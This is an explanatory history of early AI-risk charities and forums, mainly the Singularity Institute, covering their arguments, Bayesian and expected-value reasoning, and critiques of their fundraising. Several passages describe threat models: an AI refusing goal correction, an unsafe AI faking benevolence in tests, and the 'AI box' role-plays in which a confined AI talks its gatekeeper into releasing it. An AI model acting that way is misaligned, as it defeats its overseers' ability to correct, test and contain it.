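# Early organisations and online communities concerned with AI risk, and the critiques of their fundraising

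## The ideas behind the appeals: AI catastrophe, Bayesian updating and expected value

From 2000 onward, people in a few small charities and internet forums argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity, and asked the public for money to prevent it. The best documented of these groups is the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American charity that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. Its supporters gathered on a mailing list called SL4 and later on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning well. Their appeals combined a prediction about technology with simple arithmetic about belief and giving, and much of their dispute with critics is about that arithmetic.

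### The claim of catastrophe

When the appeals began, the machines they concerned did not exist. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. A superintelligence is a machine far more capable than any human in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, is not a superintelligence because it is smart only within one narrow domain.

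The argument from these machines to the end of humanity runs in four steps:

1. Someone builds an AGI.
2. The AGI improves itself, or people use it to build better ones, so quickly that a superintelligence arrives before anyone knows how to make it safe.
3. The superintelligence has goals that differ from ours.
4. People cannot stop it or correct it.

Each step is conditional on the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each of the four steps a 50% chance gets about 6% for the whole chain, while someone who gives each 90% gets about 66%. Two people can therefore disagree modestly about each step and still reach very different estimates of the danger.

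The second step is the oldest. The British statistician I. J. Good set it out in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He argued that a machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. He also wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Some quotations omit this condition. Good favoured building such a machine, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on doing so early.

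Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, raised the alarm in 1993, when he told a NASA-sponsored symposium that the human era would end shortly after people created superhuman intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called that event the Singularity, and the charity later took its name from the term. He listed humanity's physical extinction as one possible result, and not necessarily the scariest.

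Good thought it more probable than not that such a machine would be built within the twentieth century, and he was wrong. Vinge said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, based on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He allowed that the runaway might never come if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, in which case the machines of 1992 might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. The Singularity Institute was more careful about dates. In its summary of the case, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote that they could not have much confidence in human-level AI within the next few decades, but could not rule it out. They suspected that the obstacle was software needing new insight, which cannot be predicted from hardware trends.

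Yudkowsky and colleagues described two opposing effects on the speed of an intelligence explosion. Each improvement makes an AI better at finding more, but the easiest improvements come first, so each new one may take more effort than the last. They admitted that the net rate is hard to estimate, then gave two reasons to expect a high one. By the time somebody writes the software, there may be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies. Humans are also probably far below the maximum possible intelligence, since we are only the first species clever enough to build a civilisation. Bostrom thought the passage from roughly human level to superintelligence might take days rather than years. These are arguments from plausibility, and neither paper measures how fast the returns diminish. That rate matters a great deal because a slow rise would leave time to notice mistakes and fix them.

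The third step does not require the AI to be malicious. Yudkowsky and colleagues dismissed the robot rebellion as science fiction and worried instead that an indifferent AI might have other uses for the scarce resources people need to live. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence that turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories, because its only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In an earlier paper, *Existential Risks* (2002), he imagined people asking a machine to solve a mathematical problem. The machine converts the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked.

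Bostrom found nothing implausible in a superintelligence that wants only to serve humanity. The worry is that people could easily fail to give it that goal. Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that human values are extremely complicated and that people cannot see the complication by introspection, so a short list of well-meant rules will leave things out. The AI would not fix the omission for them. In their illustration, Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he judges the pill by his current values. By the same reasoning, an AI that wants paperclips would refuse to have its goals corrected.

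The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed controlling machines more intelligent than people through physical confinement or built-in rules. Vinge replied to the idea of confinement with a thought experiment about a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does. Over years of his own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Vinge thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would also make the machine less able, and that competition would then favour the dangerous models. He applied the same argument to bans, saying that the military and economic advantage of such machines is so large that outlawing them only ensures that somebody else gets them first.

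An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom distinguished such risks from disasters, even world wars, from which humanity could recover. He listed ways in which intelligent life might die out suddenly, roughly in order of likelihood, and placed "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the possibility that the world is a computer simulation that somebody switches off. He offered the ranking only as a basis for discussion.

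The Singularity Institute's proposed remedy was Friendly AI, a superintelligence whose goals are compatible with human values. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) was the first book-length treatment of the idea. Yudkowsky ruled out any safeguard that relies on the AI being stupid or misinformed, because it would fail as the AI improved. To be cautious, he also assumed that nobody could restrain an AI by force, so its goals had to be right from the start. The charity was therefore asking for money to work out how to build the dangerous machine safely, and it doubted that a ban could hold. The book's preface already directs readers to the donation page and notes that gifts are tax-deductible.

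### Bayes' rule

The people around the Institute assigned probabilities to a superintelligence destroying civilisation, although they had no past cases to count. They could do this because they treated a probability as a degree of belief, a view philosophers call subjectivism. Joyce's (2003) encyclopedia entry, *Bayes' theorem*, says the cornerstone of the subjectivist method is the theorem's central insight that data confirm a hypothesis if its truth makes those data probable.

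Bayesian updating means revising a probability in proportion to how strongly new evidence favours one hypothesis over another. In the form that uses odds, the rule is a single multiplication:

**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, explains it with a medical test. In a group of patients, one is sick for every four who are healthy. The test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so the likelihood ratio is 3:1. A positive result raises the odds that a patient is sick from 1:4 to 3:4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

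If someone gives a hypothesis a 1% chance of being true, the odds are 1 to 99. Evidence that is ten times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false changes the odds to 10 to 99, which is 10 chances in 109, or about 9%. In 2,000 such cases, the hypothesis would be true in 20 and false in 1,980. If the evidence appears in half of the true cases (10) and one in twenty of the false ones (99), it appears in 109 cases, and the hypothesis is true in 10 of them.

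So even after fairly strong evidence, the hypothesis is still probably false. But it is nine times as probable as before, and that increase would matter to someone deciding whether to buy insurance. Both descriptions are correct, which is one reason people can agree about a piece of evidence and still misunderstand each other.

The starting probability matters as much as the evidence. Someone who began at one in a million and accepted the same tenfold evidence would end near one in 100,000, while someone who began at exactly zero would stay there, since zero times anything is zero. According to Gizmodo, Good gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could learn from new data if any arose.

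A clinic can measure both halves of the likelihood ratio for a medical test, but for AI catastrophe somebody has to judge them. People tend to neglect how often the evidence would appear if the hypothesis were false. Clever people have written persuasive essays about many disasters that never came, so the ratio for one more essay about the end of the world may be close to 1. Two independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, would raise the 1% above to just over 50%. But two essays by friends who have read each other's drafts aren't independent, so multiplying their ratios inflates the answer.

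Bayes' rule can also show why it is hard to establish that an AI is safe. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it became powerful. If that is right, a dangerous machine is nearly as likely as a safe one to behave well in a test, so good behaviour is only weak evidence of safety. A sceptic may fairly reply that if good behaviour cannot count against the hypothesis that an AI is dangerous, the hypothesis is harder to refute but no more likely to be true.

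### Expected value

A probability alone doesn't tell a donor what to do. For that the Institute's supporters used expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a project has one chance in a million of saving all 8 billion people alive, and otherwise saves nobody. Its expected value is

(1/1,000,000 × 8,000,000,000) + (999,999/1,000,000 × 0) = 8,000 lives.

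By this standard, the project is eight times as good as one that is certain to save 1,000 people, even though it will almost certainly save no one. If the project cost $1 million, that would be $125 per expected life saved.

Few of the writers who worried about extinction counted only the 8 billion people alive today. On Bostrom's account, an existential disaster harms the course of civilisation for all time to come, so the people who would otherwise have lived later also count, and the total becomes very large. His later paper *Existential Risk* concludes that, on many theories of value, even relatively small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value.

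The weakest part of this calculation is the tiny probability. If the chance is really one in a billion, the same project saves 8 expected lives, and the cost per expected life saved rises to $125,000. Few people have an intuition for the difference between a millionth and a billionth, and no experiment can provide one here, yet the comparison with other charities depends on that difference. The calculation also has to include the ways a project could do harm. An organisation that draws talented people towards building powerful AI might increase the danger it set out to reduce, in which case the expected number of lives saved would be negative. Some critics object to the method itself, and use the term "Pascal's mugging" for cases where a tiny probability of an enormous payoff seems to dictate what one should do.

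The modest version of the argument doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. Bostrom wrote only that superintelligence deserved serious thought, even from someone who gave it a small chance of arriving soon, because of what would follow if it did. This supports paying attention to superintelligence, but an argument for donating to a particular organisation needs further premises.

### What a donor can check

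A cautious donor can ask a charity for its accounts, its results and its reasons for needing more money. Accounts are easy to get in the United States, where charities file an annual financial return, Form 990, with the tax authority, and the public can read it. Some charities can also show their results easily. One that hands out mosquito nets can count them, and researchers can compare malaria deaths in districts with and without nets. To judge whether the charity needs more money, the donor can ask whether the next gift would buy more nets or only add to its bank balance.

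A charity that exists to prevent AI catastrophe can publish its accounts like any other, but its results are hard to verify because success means that a catastrophe does not happen. If the century ends without AI killing everyone, the charity's research may have made the difference, other people may have solved the problem, or there may never have been a problem. An outside observer could not tell these cases apart, and if the charity failed and everyone died, nobody would be left to evaluate it. Bayes' rule shows that donors cannot judge the charity by the years before superintelligence exists either. Those years would pass without catastrophe whether the charity was useful or useless, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and donors learn nothing about the charity from the absence of catastrophe.

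Judging the gifts in hindsight would be unfair in any case. Before the first atomic test, some of the people involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom counts it as a real existential risk at the time, because people have to act on the probabilities their knowledge supports. If he is right, a gift can have been sensible even if the danger proves imaginary. But this also means that finding the danger to be imaginary would not be enough to show that a gift was foolish.

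In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues pointed to intermediate steps: early research, the people they had gathered, the Singularity Summit (an annual conference) and a programme for visiting fellows. They said they were too small to do all the needed research, and they invited outsiders to send cost-benefit analyses. A donor can count papers and fellows and ask competent people whether the papers are any good, but how much a good paper lowers the chance of extinction remains a matter of judgement.

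Critics of the appeals have asked both whether the danger is real and whether giving money to this organisation reduces it. These questions are easily confused, but they are separate factors in the calculation. If the danger is 10% and a gift removes one part in 100,000 of it, multiplying the two gives the one-in-a-million chance in the example above. Someone who thinks the danger is a fantasy sets the first factor near zero, while someone who fully believes in the danger but thinks the organisation incompetent or its plan mistaken sets the second near zero, which makes the gift worth just as little. Better evidence for the danger does not raise the second factor, and may even lower it if wide acceptance of the danger brings in governments and universities with far larger budgets.

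The computer scientist Bill Hibbard raised an early example of the second kind of doubt in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003). He shared the Institute's aim of safe AI but attacked its way of pursuing it. Yudkowsky had written that he expected any regulations Congress adopted to be "completely unworkable". Hibbard called the neglect of politics a fundamental error because he thought safe AI would have to come through the political process.

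## Mailing lists and the founding of the Singularity Institute, 1996–2004

Hibbard argued with the Institute on SL4, an email list that Yudkowsky had started in 2000. Much of the charity's early activity took place on lists like it. Yudkowsky met his co-founder Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, on an older list called Extropians. The first donors were mostly futurists and transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome present human limits. This account comes from *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of the Wikipedia article on the Institute, which is detailed but reads as if a supporter wrote it.

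### From the Extropians to SL4

Max More and Tom Bell formed the Extropy Institute in 1990 to bring together people interested in emerging technologies, life extension and the future, as Natasha Vita-More (2006) wrote in a letter to its members. At first only paying members could join its email list, and they could not copy posts to anyone else. Nobody archived the list's early years. When Yudkowsky (1999) found this out, he compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria.

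According to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, the members included Bostrom, Drexler, the economist Robin Hanson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the programmer Hal Finney and Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks. In September 1998 they spent two weeks debating the Singularity. In one post, Finney asked whether people could understand posthumans at all (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Vinge also joined the debate.

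Max More doubted that a self-improving AI would keep improving without running into bottlenecks. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky answered with the example of Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that had done well at game-playing and circuit design. He agreed that Eurisko was a precedent for getting stuck, because it could not program new domains for itself. He claimed that this would be the last bottleneck, but called the claim "just a guess" and allowed that progress might stall right at human level and that More "could be right".

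In April 1999, when he was 19, Yudkowsky started a narrower list for people he called Singularitarians. In *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999) he said that the Extropians had three complaints about their own list: too little discussion of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do anything, and too many poor posts. The new list was for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". (Its charter gives the launch as Sunday 11 March, and later chronologies repeat the month, but 11 March 1999 was a Thursday. The covering email gives 11 April, which was a Sunday.)

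Yudkowsky approved each member himself and asked applicants for their intended first post, or for a reason why he should be begging them to join. He especially wanted "Internet tycoons". He wrote that the movement had more brains than money, so he would relax the standard of dedication for any millionaire who was even slightly interested. Members could post an article, someone could respond and the author could answer, but the exchange had to stop there. The charter also ruled out discussing philosophy, ethics and whether a future is desirable in principle, and anyone who wanted to discuss those had to go back to the Extropians. Under these rules, members would have agreed about the goal even if it was a bad one, so their agreement was poor evidence that it was good.

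The SL4 mailing list followed, with its first email on 6 February 2000. Its name stands for "Shock Level Four", from a scale Yudkowsky had devised to measure which future technologies a person can think about calmly. Someone at level two, he wrote, can consider exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair", while level four covered the most shocking technologies. A note by the Foresight Institute, a Californian organisation concerned mainly with nanotechnology, advised readers that they had probably found their level when the lower ones seemed boring and the higher ones flaky. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, by a participant in SL4, describes AGI as the biggest subject on the list.

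Yudkowsky complained that people used the levels to describe the ideas that fascinated them instead of the ones they could consider without shock. A bigger problem is that the scale has no place for someone who understands an idea and isn't shocked by it but thinks it's false, so a sceptic about superintelligence looks like someone who hasn't caught up yet.

Yudkowsky (2002) called SL4 a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" list, and preferred advanced topics to going over the basics again. The chat room was looser, and according to SL4's page about it, a dozen or more people were there at any time. It ran on a machine shared with the Extropy Institute, and many of the same people used both institutes' rooms. The page gives times in "Singularity Standard Time", meaning the time in Atlanta, where the Singularity Institute was based.

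In 2002 Yudkowsky twice acted out a version of Vinge's prisoner scenario, playing a confined AI while someone else played the gatekeeper. Both gatekeepers let him out. These "AI box" games became well known in the community, though two people's choices in a role-play are weak evidence about real machines.

### The plan and the founding

On 1 September 1999 Yudkowsky (1999) asked the Extropians who had first funded their institute and Foresight, how the founders had found volunteers and when the two organisations had incorporated. He added that nobody should take the question as a promise. Later that month he told the Singularitarians about a plan, and on 1 January 2000 he published it as *The Plan to Singularity*.

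Yudkowsky thought that a war fought with nanotechnology could kill everyone, and that the best protection was to create a smarter-than-human mind first. He wanted to build a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than people but can set off Good's intelligence explosion by redesigning itself. He aimed to build it by 2010, and preferably by 2005. These dates were his estimate of the deadline for beating nanotechnology, not a prediction of when seed AI was most likely to arrive.

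He believed that no single project could afford to write such a program, so the plan went through commerce:

1. Volunteers would write an open-source AI architecture, with a new programming language called Flare.
2. Companies would adopt it because it made software cheaper to write and debug.
3. The profits would create an industry, whose improvements would flow back into the shared code.
4. Singularitarians would use the result to build the seed AI and run it on rented supercomputers.

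A non-profit institute would pay for the prototype and the final project. Yudkowsky expected its first money to come from foundations and most of the rest from Silicon Valley millionaires, since even charities that ask for small gifts typically get 80% of their funds from a few large donors. He also wanted supporters to be ready to oppose or evade AI regulation. If American law became too inconvenient, the open-source work could move to Australia or, if necessary, China.

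Yudkowsky, by then 20, founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. The exact day is unsettled. The Wikipedia copy gives 22 July and omits Sabine Atkins, while an online chronology, *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, gives 27 July and includes her. Yudkowsky's own note in the plan gives only the month. The founders sought charitable status in order to build an AI themselves. On Form 990 the Institute stated its primary purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and it kept that wording until 2006.

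By September Yudkowsky had declared large parts of the plan obsolete. While rewriting *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a design document first published in 1998, he came to think that a seed AI might need far fewer resources than he had thought. If so, a small private team could do the whole job without an industry or open source. He kept the old plan as a fallback in case the problem turned out to be harder. This first revision made the project faster and removed most of the outsiders who might have looked at the code, but it had little to do with safety.

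### From speed to safety

In October 2000 someone on the Extropians list questioned a claim about how much good a donation to the Extropy Institute would do. Yudkowsky replied that if the institute spent $1 million in its lifetime and contributed 0.01 percent to a successful Singularity, its work would be worth 600,000 lives, given a world population of six billion. That came to "six lives for ten dollars", which he doubted the Red Cross could match. He said the answer would be the same if the institute made the Singularity happen four days sooner. About 150,000 people die each day, which is consistent with his figure.

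Samantha Atkins, a list member (not Sabine Atkins), hoped he was joking. She was not at all sure that reaching the Singularity would save billions of lives rather than destroy them. Brian Atkins (2000) answered that Yudkowsky meant a friendly Singularity.

That reply assumes the point she was questioning. If hurrying raises the chance of killing everyone by one in 10,000, the expected loss is 600,000 lives, as many as the four days were supposed to save. So hurrying to save four days is justified only if it raises that chance by less than one in 10,000. Yudkowsky did have an argument for speed, since he believed that delay was also dangerous and that nanotechnology might come first. But nobody in the exchange could measure either risk, and whether haste is justified depends on which is larger.

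Yudkowsky released a draft of *Creating Friendly AI* in April 2001 and completed it in June. In it, he took the danger from AI itself more seriously. He treated the differences between human and machine psychology as partly a matter of design. An AI would have none of the complex tendencies that people are born with unless its programmers put them in. It would not be naturally arrogant or competitive, but it would have no natural empathy either, so the programmers would have to supply the goodwill.

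Yudkowsky later dated his real change of mind to between 2000 and 2003. The *Timeline* describes what he called his "naturalistic awakening" as the realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. This undermined the plan of 2000, under which the seed AI was to improve itself until it could decide what to do next. Leaving that decision to the machine, and hurrying to build it, made sense only if great intelligence brought good values with it.

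By 2004 the Institute had changed its policy to match. In the May issue of its bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, the new executive director, Tyler Emerson (2004), wrote that the Institute would not start a project with a major potential for existential risk until it had proved that the net result would be good for all of humanity. Emerson called *Creating Friendly AI* an informal precursor of the formal theory that such a proof would require. Yet the same bulletin advised readers who wanted to accelerate the Singularity to accelerate the development of AI. The Institute still held its older aim, but the theory of Friendliness was now supposed to come first.

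The same month, Yudkowsky published "Collective Volition", later called "Coherent Extrapolated Volition". It proposed giving an AI a procedure for inferring what people truly want from what they do, rather than a finished set of values. An interview in the bulletin helps to explain the appeal. In it, Yudkowsky said that anyone who recognises Gandhi as an ideal already shares a moral frame of reference with him, even if they are less advanced, and that a Friendly AI could advance further in the same direction than any human had. The proposal avoids having to write down every human value in advance, but it still needs a way to tell which of a person's actions reveal what they truly want and which are mistakes, and a way to combine the answers of people who disagree.

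### What the donors paid for

The Institute could take tax-deductible gifts from 8 April 2001. That day, in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, Yudkowsky (2001) told the Extropians that it accepted cheques and PayPal. In a longer announcement on Foresight's website, he wrote that the Institute was analysing seed AI and Friendly AI and had begun to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other projects. Its long-term purpose was to bring about the Singularity directly.

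The first large piece of software the Institute offered was Flare, a holdover from the old plan. It launched the project on 23 July 2001 under Dmitriy Myshkin, as an open-source programming language that borrowed from Python, Java, Lisp and several others. According to the Wikipedia copy, the Institute quietly shelved the work less than a year later, having decided that inventing a new language for the problem of AI only showed ignorance of the problem's theoretical foundations. It formally cancelled the project in 2003. The Institute deserves credit for abandoning a bad idea after a year, but it had no working software to show its 2001 donors.

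The Wikipedia copy calls 2002 the Institute's best year so far and says that funding had doubled every year since the founding. It gives no totals, and funding can double easily when it starts low. In November 2002, the board members who had been funding Yudkowsky's research fellowship announced that they would stop. According to *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, they did so "solely due to our finances" and still thought the Institute well worth helping. The Institute's main fund was unaffected. Yudkowsky told the list that he had savings and a stopgap gift from an earlier major donor.

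Finney advised Yudkowsky to list what he had accomplished in the past year or two, compare it with the goals he had set, and write new goals for the next one or two years, because potential funders would want to see this. He also urged him to get a degree, as Drexler had done, since credentials often count for more than ideas. And he said that Yudkowsky's date of 2008 for the Singularity, if he still held to it, had never seemed credible. Finney sympathised with the cause, and a donor could check everything he asked for without first deciding whether superintelligence was coming.

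The fellowship remained the main thing to fund. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), an outside review of the Institute's tax returns, found that all the grants the Institute reported for 2002 to 2004 went to Yudkowsky for work on AI. In April 2003 he wrote on SL4 that the Institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he planned a book on rationality to attract talented people.

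The dispute with Hibbard broke out on SL4 the following month. On his page *SIAI critique*, Hibbard accused his opponents of contempt for the democratic process and said they reminded him of the Marxists he had debated in the 1960s and 1970s. He cited, among other messages, one in which Samantha Atkins (2003) wrote that most Americans believed in demons and could not find Iraq on a map. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher with his own project, suggested that much of the disagreement stemmed from different views of how quickly the Singularity would develop. This is a good explanation, because legislatures can do little about a machine that becomes superintelligent in days but could do a lot about one that takes years. The Institute did ask Hibbard to draft an enforceable regulation, and he wrote one.

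Emerson's bulletin, the clearest record of the money, lists nine donors for March and April 2004. One gave $7,000, another $1,200, and two gave $200 each. The other five gave between $10 and $150 a month. If every monthly donor paid in both months, the total was $9,160, and about three-quarters of it came from one person, which is close to what Yudkowsky had predicted in the plan.

Readers also volunteered their time, meeting in a chat room every Sunday evening to plan the week's work, and some took on larger roles. Christian Rovner had become volunteer coordinator in 2002, and Michael Anissimov volunteered for two years before the Institute named him advocacy director. One of the $200 donors was named Michael Wilson, and in June the Institute announced a British software engineer of the same name as its second researcher.

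Emerson also announced a matching challenge, in which large donors would match up to $10,000 in other donations. All the money would go towards a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky, so that he could finish the theory of Friendliness. The challenge ran from July to October and raised $35,000, according to the Wikipedia copy. The request was modest and had a clear purpose, and a donor could easily confirm that Yudkowsky was still at work. Emerson's other claims were harder to check. He wrote that the framework for the world's first AGI was "close to completion" and that the Institute was ready to start forming a development team, which then had two confirmed members. According to the Wikipedia copy of November 2005, the Institute still had only a tentative plan to build the AI in C++ or Java one day.

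The Institute had also begun to gain well-known supporters. Bostrom joined its new advisory board in October 2004, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil joined later that year. Yudkowsky (2002) had earlier complained on SL4 that Kurzweil cared only about predicting the Singularity and responded to the idea of influencing it with "blank incomprehension".

Like the Singularity Institute, Goertzel (2004) sought money from the SL4 mailing list. In December 2004 he announced a fundraising drive for his own non-profit, because consulting work was paying for his AGI project far too slowly. Readers who accepted that AGI was coming could now give to the Institute, which wanted to finish its theory of safety first, or to Goertzel, who was already building. In February 2005 the Institute moved from Atlanta to Silicon Valley, where dozens of its donors and supporters lived, and that December the investor Peter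 Thiel began matching donations to it.

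## Donors, conferences and the first accounts, 2005–2011

Thiel's challenge had a limit of $100,000, ten times the limit of the Institute's 2004 challenge. It ran from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and Thiel joined the Institute's board of advisors six days before it closed. By then the Institute had been in California for a year.

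Running a charity in the Bay Area is expensive, and people later asked why the Institute had to be there. In the comments on *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), a LessWrong reader's first attempt to analyse the Institute's accounts, someone suggested that it would never have won Thiel's support if it had been based in Atlanta. He pointed to the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and was receiving gifts of millions of dollars within a year or two of moving from Florida to San Francisco. Wikipedia was also growing quickly, so those gifts might have come anyway, but it is plausible that rich donors prefer to meet the people they fund.

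### What a match adds

Matching challenges appeal to donors because a $100 gift becomes $200 if it arrives before the deadline and while the total is still under the limit. Whether the gift really brings in another $100 depends on what would have happened without it.

Suppose the limit is $100,000 and the other donors give $60,000. If the large donor keeps the unclaimed $40,000, one more gift of $100 brings in $200. But if the other donors were going to reach the limit anyway, the extra $100 draws no match, because the large donor pays $100,000 with or without it. And a large donor who means to hand over the full $100,000 whatever happens isn't matching anything. For a small gift, then:

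**expected match = gift × chance that the challenge falls short × chance that the large donor then keeps the unclaimed money**

Someone who puts both chances at 50% should expect a gift of $100 to draw $25 from the large donor. Even this estimate is too high if the large donor would have given the unclaimed money to an equally good charity.

A challenge can still raise more money overall. A deadline may prompt people who would otherwise have put off giving, and a large donor's commitment is a sign that someone with a lot of money at stake has looked at the charity. Some small donors will only be giving next year's gift early, though, and the total for a single challenge doesn't show how much came from them and how much from new donors.

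Thiel gave the Institute another $125,000 in 2007, which suggests he might have given something in 2006 even without a match. But the response to the challenge may instead have persuaded him to keep giving.

The Institute used the same method five years later. From 21 December 2010 to 20 January 2011, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and another donor, Edwin Evans, matched gifts dollar for dollar up to $125,000. If other donors gave the full $125,000, the challenge would raise $250,000, nearly half the Institute's 2009 budget.

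Tallinn had looked into the Institute's ideas before he gave. Its staff told GiveWell (2011), an organisation that evaluates charities for donors, that he spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for anyone with a good rebuttal and concluded that he couldn't find one. That is more checking than most donors do, but it is only modest evidence that the ideas were right. Few people who think an idea is silly have prepared a careful case against it, and many of the Institute's supporters lived in the Bay Area, so a search of a few days could easily have failed even if the ideas were wrong.

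### The Singularity Summits and the changing mission

The Institute, Kurzweil and Thiel launched the Singularity Summit at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. Bostrom, Drexler, Max More and Yudkowsky spoke, as did the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who were much less enthusiastic about the Singularity than Kurzweil was. The Summit became an annual event, held in or near San Francisco in 2007, 2008 and 2010 and in New York in 2009 and 2011. Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, spoke at the 2010 Summit.

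Entry to the Summit was free until 2008, when the Institute began to charge for registration and take sponsorship. The 2007 Summit cost $101,577, which would have used up most of Thiel's gift that year. By 2010 the event was making a surplus. In December 2012 the Institute sold it to Singularity University, a separate organisation that Kurzweil co-founded.

While the Summit grew, the Institute twice rewrote the mission it reported to the tax authority. In May 2007 it changed the mission from creating a Friendly, self-improving AI to "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", which is much the same aim with more emphasis on safety. Under the much broader 2010 version, the Institute would develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, support research, build a research community and "otherwise improve the probability of humanity surviving future technological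 advances".

The new wording was a fairer description of a charity that ran conferences and published papers. It also made failure harder to spot, because almost any talk or internship might improve humanity's chances a little, whereas the Institute had clearly not created a Friendly AI.

The Institute's retreat from building AI was also uneven. In September 2007 it made Goertzel its director of research, less than three years after he competed with it for the SL4 readers' money. In July 2008 it helped him found OpenCog, an AGI project, and a Google scheme paid for 11 interns to work on it that summer. The Institute still lacked the proof of safety that Emerson's 2004 policy required before any dangerous project. Supporting OpenCog was consistent with that policy only if the Institute thought the project was too far from AGI to be dangerous, and donors who agreed had less reason to fund it.

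### Three ways to pay for the work

Bostrom, who was on the Institute's advisory board, found a different source of money. James Martin, a wealthy information technology entrepreneur, planned to fund research on the future at Oxford, where Bostrom worked. Bostrom made his case to the university's fundraisers. According to Ough (2025) in *The Misfit Prodigy*, Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, and a small part of it went to Bostrom's new Future of Humanity Institute. That part was enough to employ a few people for three years.

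On its first website, the Oxford institute said that it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". In its early years it had a director and three salaried researchers, including Sandberg. His *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) reports that Martin's money came through a new Oxford school named after him and, after several extensions, reached £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. The institute also took part in a project on human enhancement that the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008.

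This money came with conditions. Sandberg recalls that the researchers felt obliged to write papers that other academics would recognise, sometimes on less relevant subjects, "just to pay the bills". Outside faculty members sat on the hiring panels. For the first few years the main subject was the ethics of enhancing human abilities. AI risk was among the researchers' chief worries, but it became a major part of their academic work only after Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. The institute held its first AI conference in January 2011.

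The conditions had advantages too. Referees and appointment panels let outsiders reject poor work or poor candidates, and the Singularity Institute had no equivalent. Oxford's name also helped people take an odd subject seriously. But the university could withdraw its support, and the Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024 after a long dispute with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy.

Bostrom's institute at Oxford also relied on rich individuals. It reported that about half of its budget for the year to September 2009 came from philanthropists, who gave roughly £231,000. A single unnamed person gave £161,308 of that. This implies a total budget of about £460,000, somewhat more than the Singularity Institute's.

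The Lifeboat Foundation, an American non-profit under Eric Klien, was also concerned with existential risks but relied on small gifts and a very large number of advisers. Commenters on *SIAI Fundraising* counted more than 1,000 people on its advisory boards. They said the foundation looked for anyone with even a slight connection to its subjects and politely asked them to join. Those who agreed got a profile on its website and an occasional email. Klien prepared the foundation's 2011 tax return himself. Since joining takes an adviser almost no effort, a long list of names is weak evidence that many people have examined the foundation's work and think it useful.

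| Organisation | Mission | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute | Safe self-improving AI and, from 2010, human survival more broadly | A president, a few research fellows and a small support staff | Private gifts and Summit income; a budget of $541,080 in 2009 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Understanding humanity's long-term prospects | A director and three salaried researchers at first | Oxford's Martin School, research grants and private gifts |
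| Lifeboat Foundation | Helping humanity survive existential risks | A president and more than 1,000 advisers | Small gifts |

Donors could try to compare the organisations' results, as the LessWrong post *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* did for the Singularity Institute and the Oxford institute. It counted only concrete outputs and ignored successful fundraisers and new staff, which is sensible because raising money is not an achievement in itself. But counting papers and citations favours an organisation whose funders demand papers. By Sandberg's count, the Oxford institute produced 40 journal papers and 5 books from November 2005 to July 2007, though he admits that some of this may have served the grants more than the mission. For 2009 the Singularity Institute could list five papers and five talks, four of them at its own Summit. Such a count also treats a paper on memory-enhancing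 drugs as equal to one on controlling a superintelligence.

### Reinhart reads the tax returns

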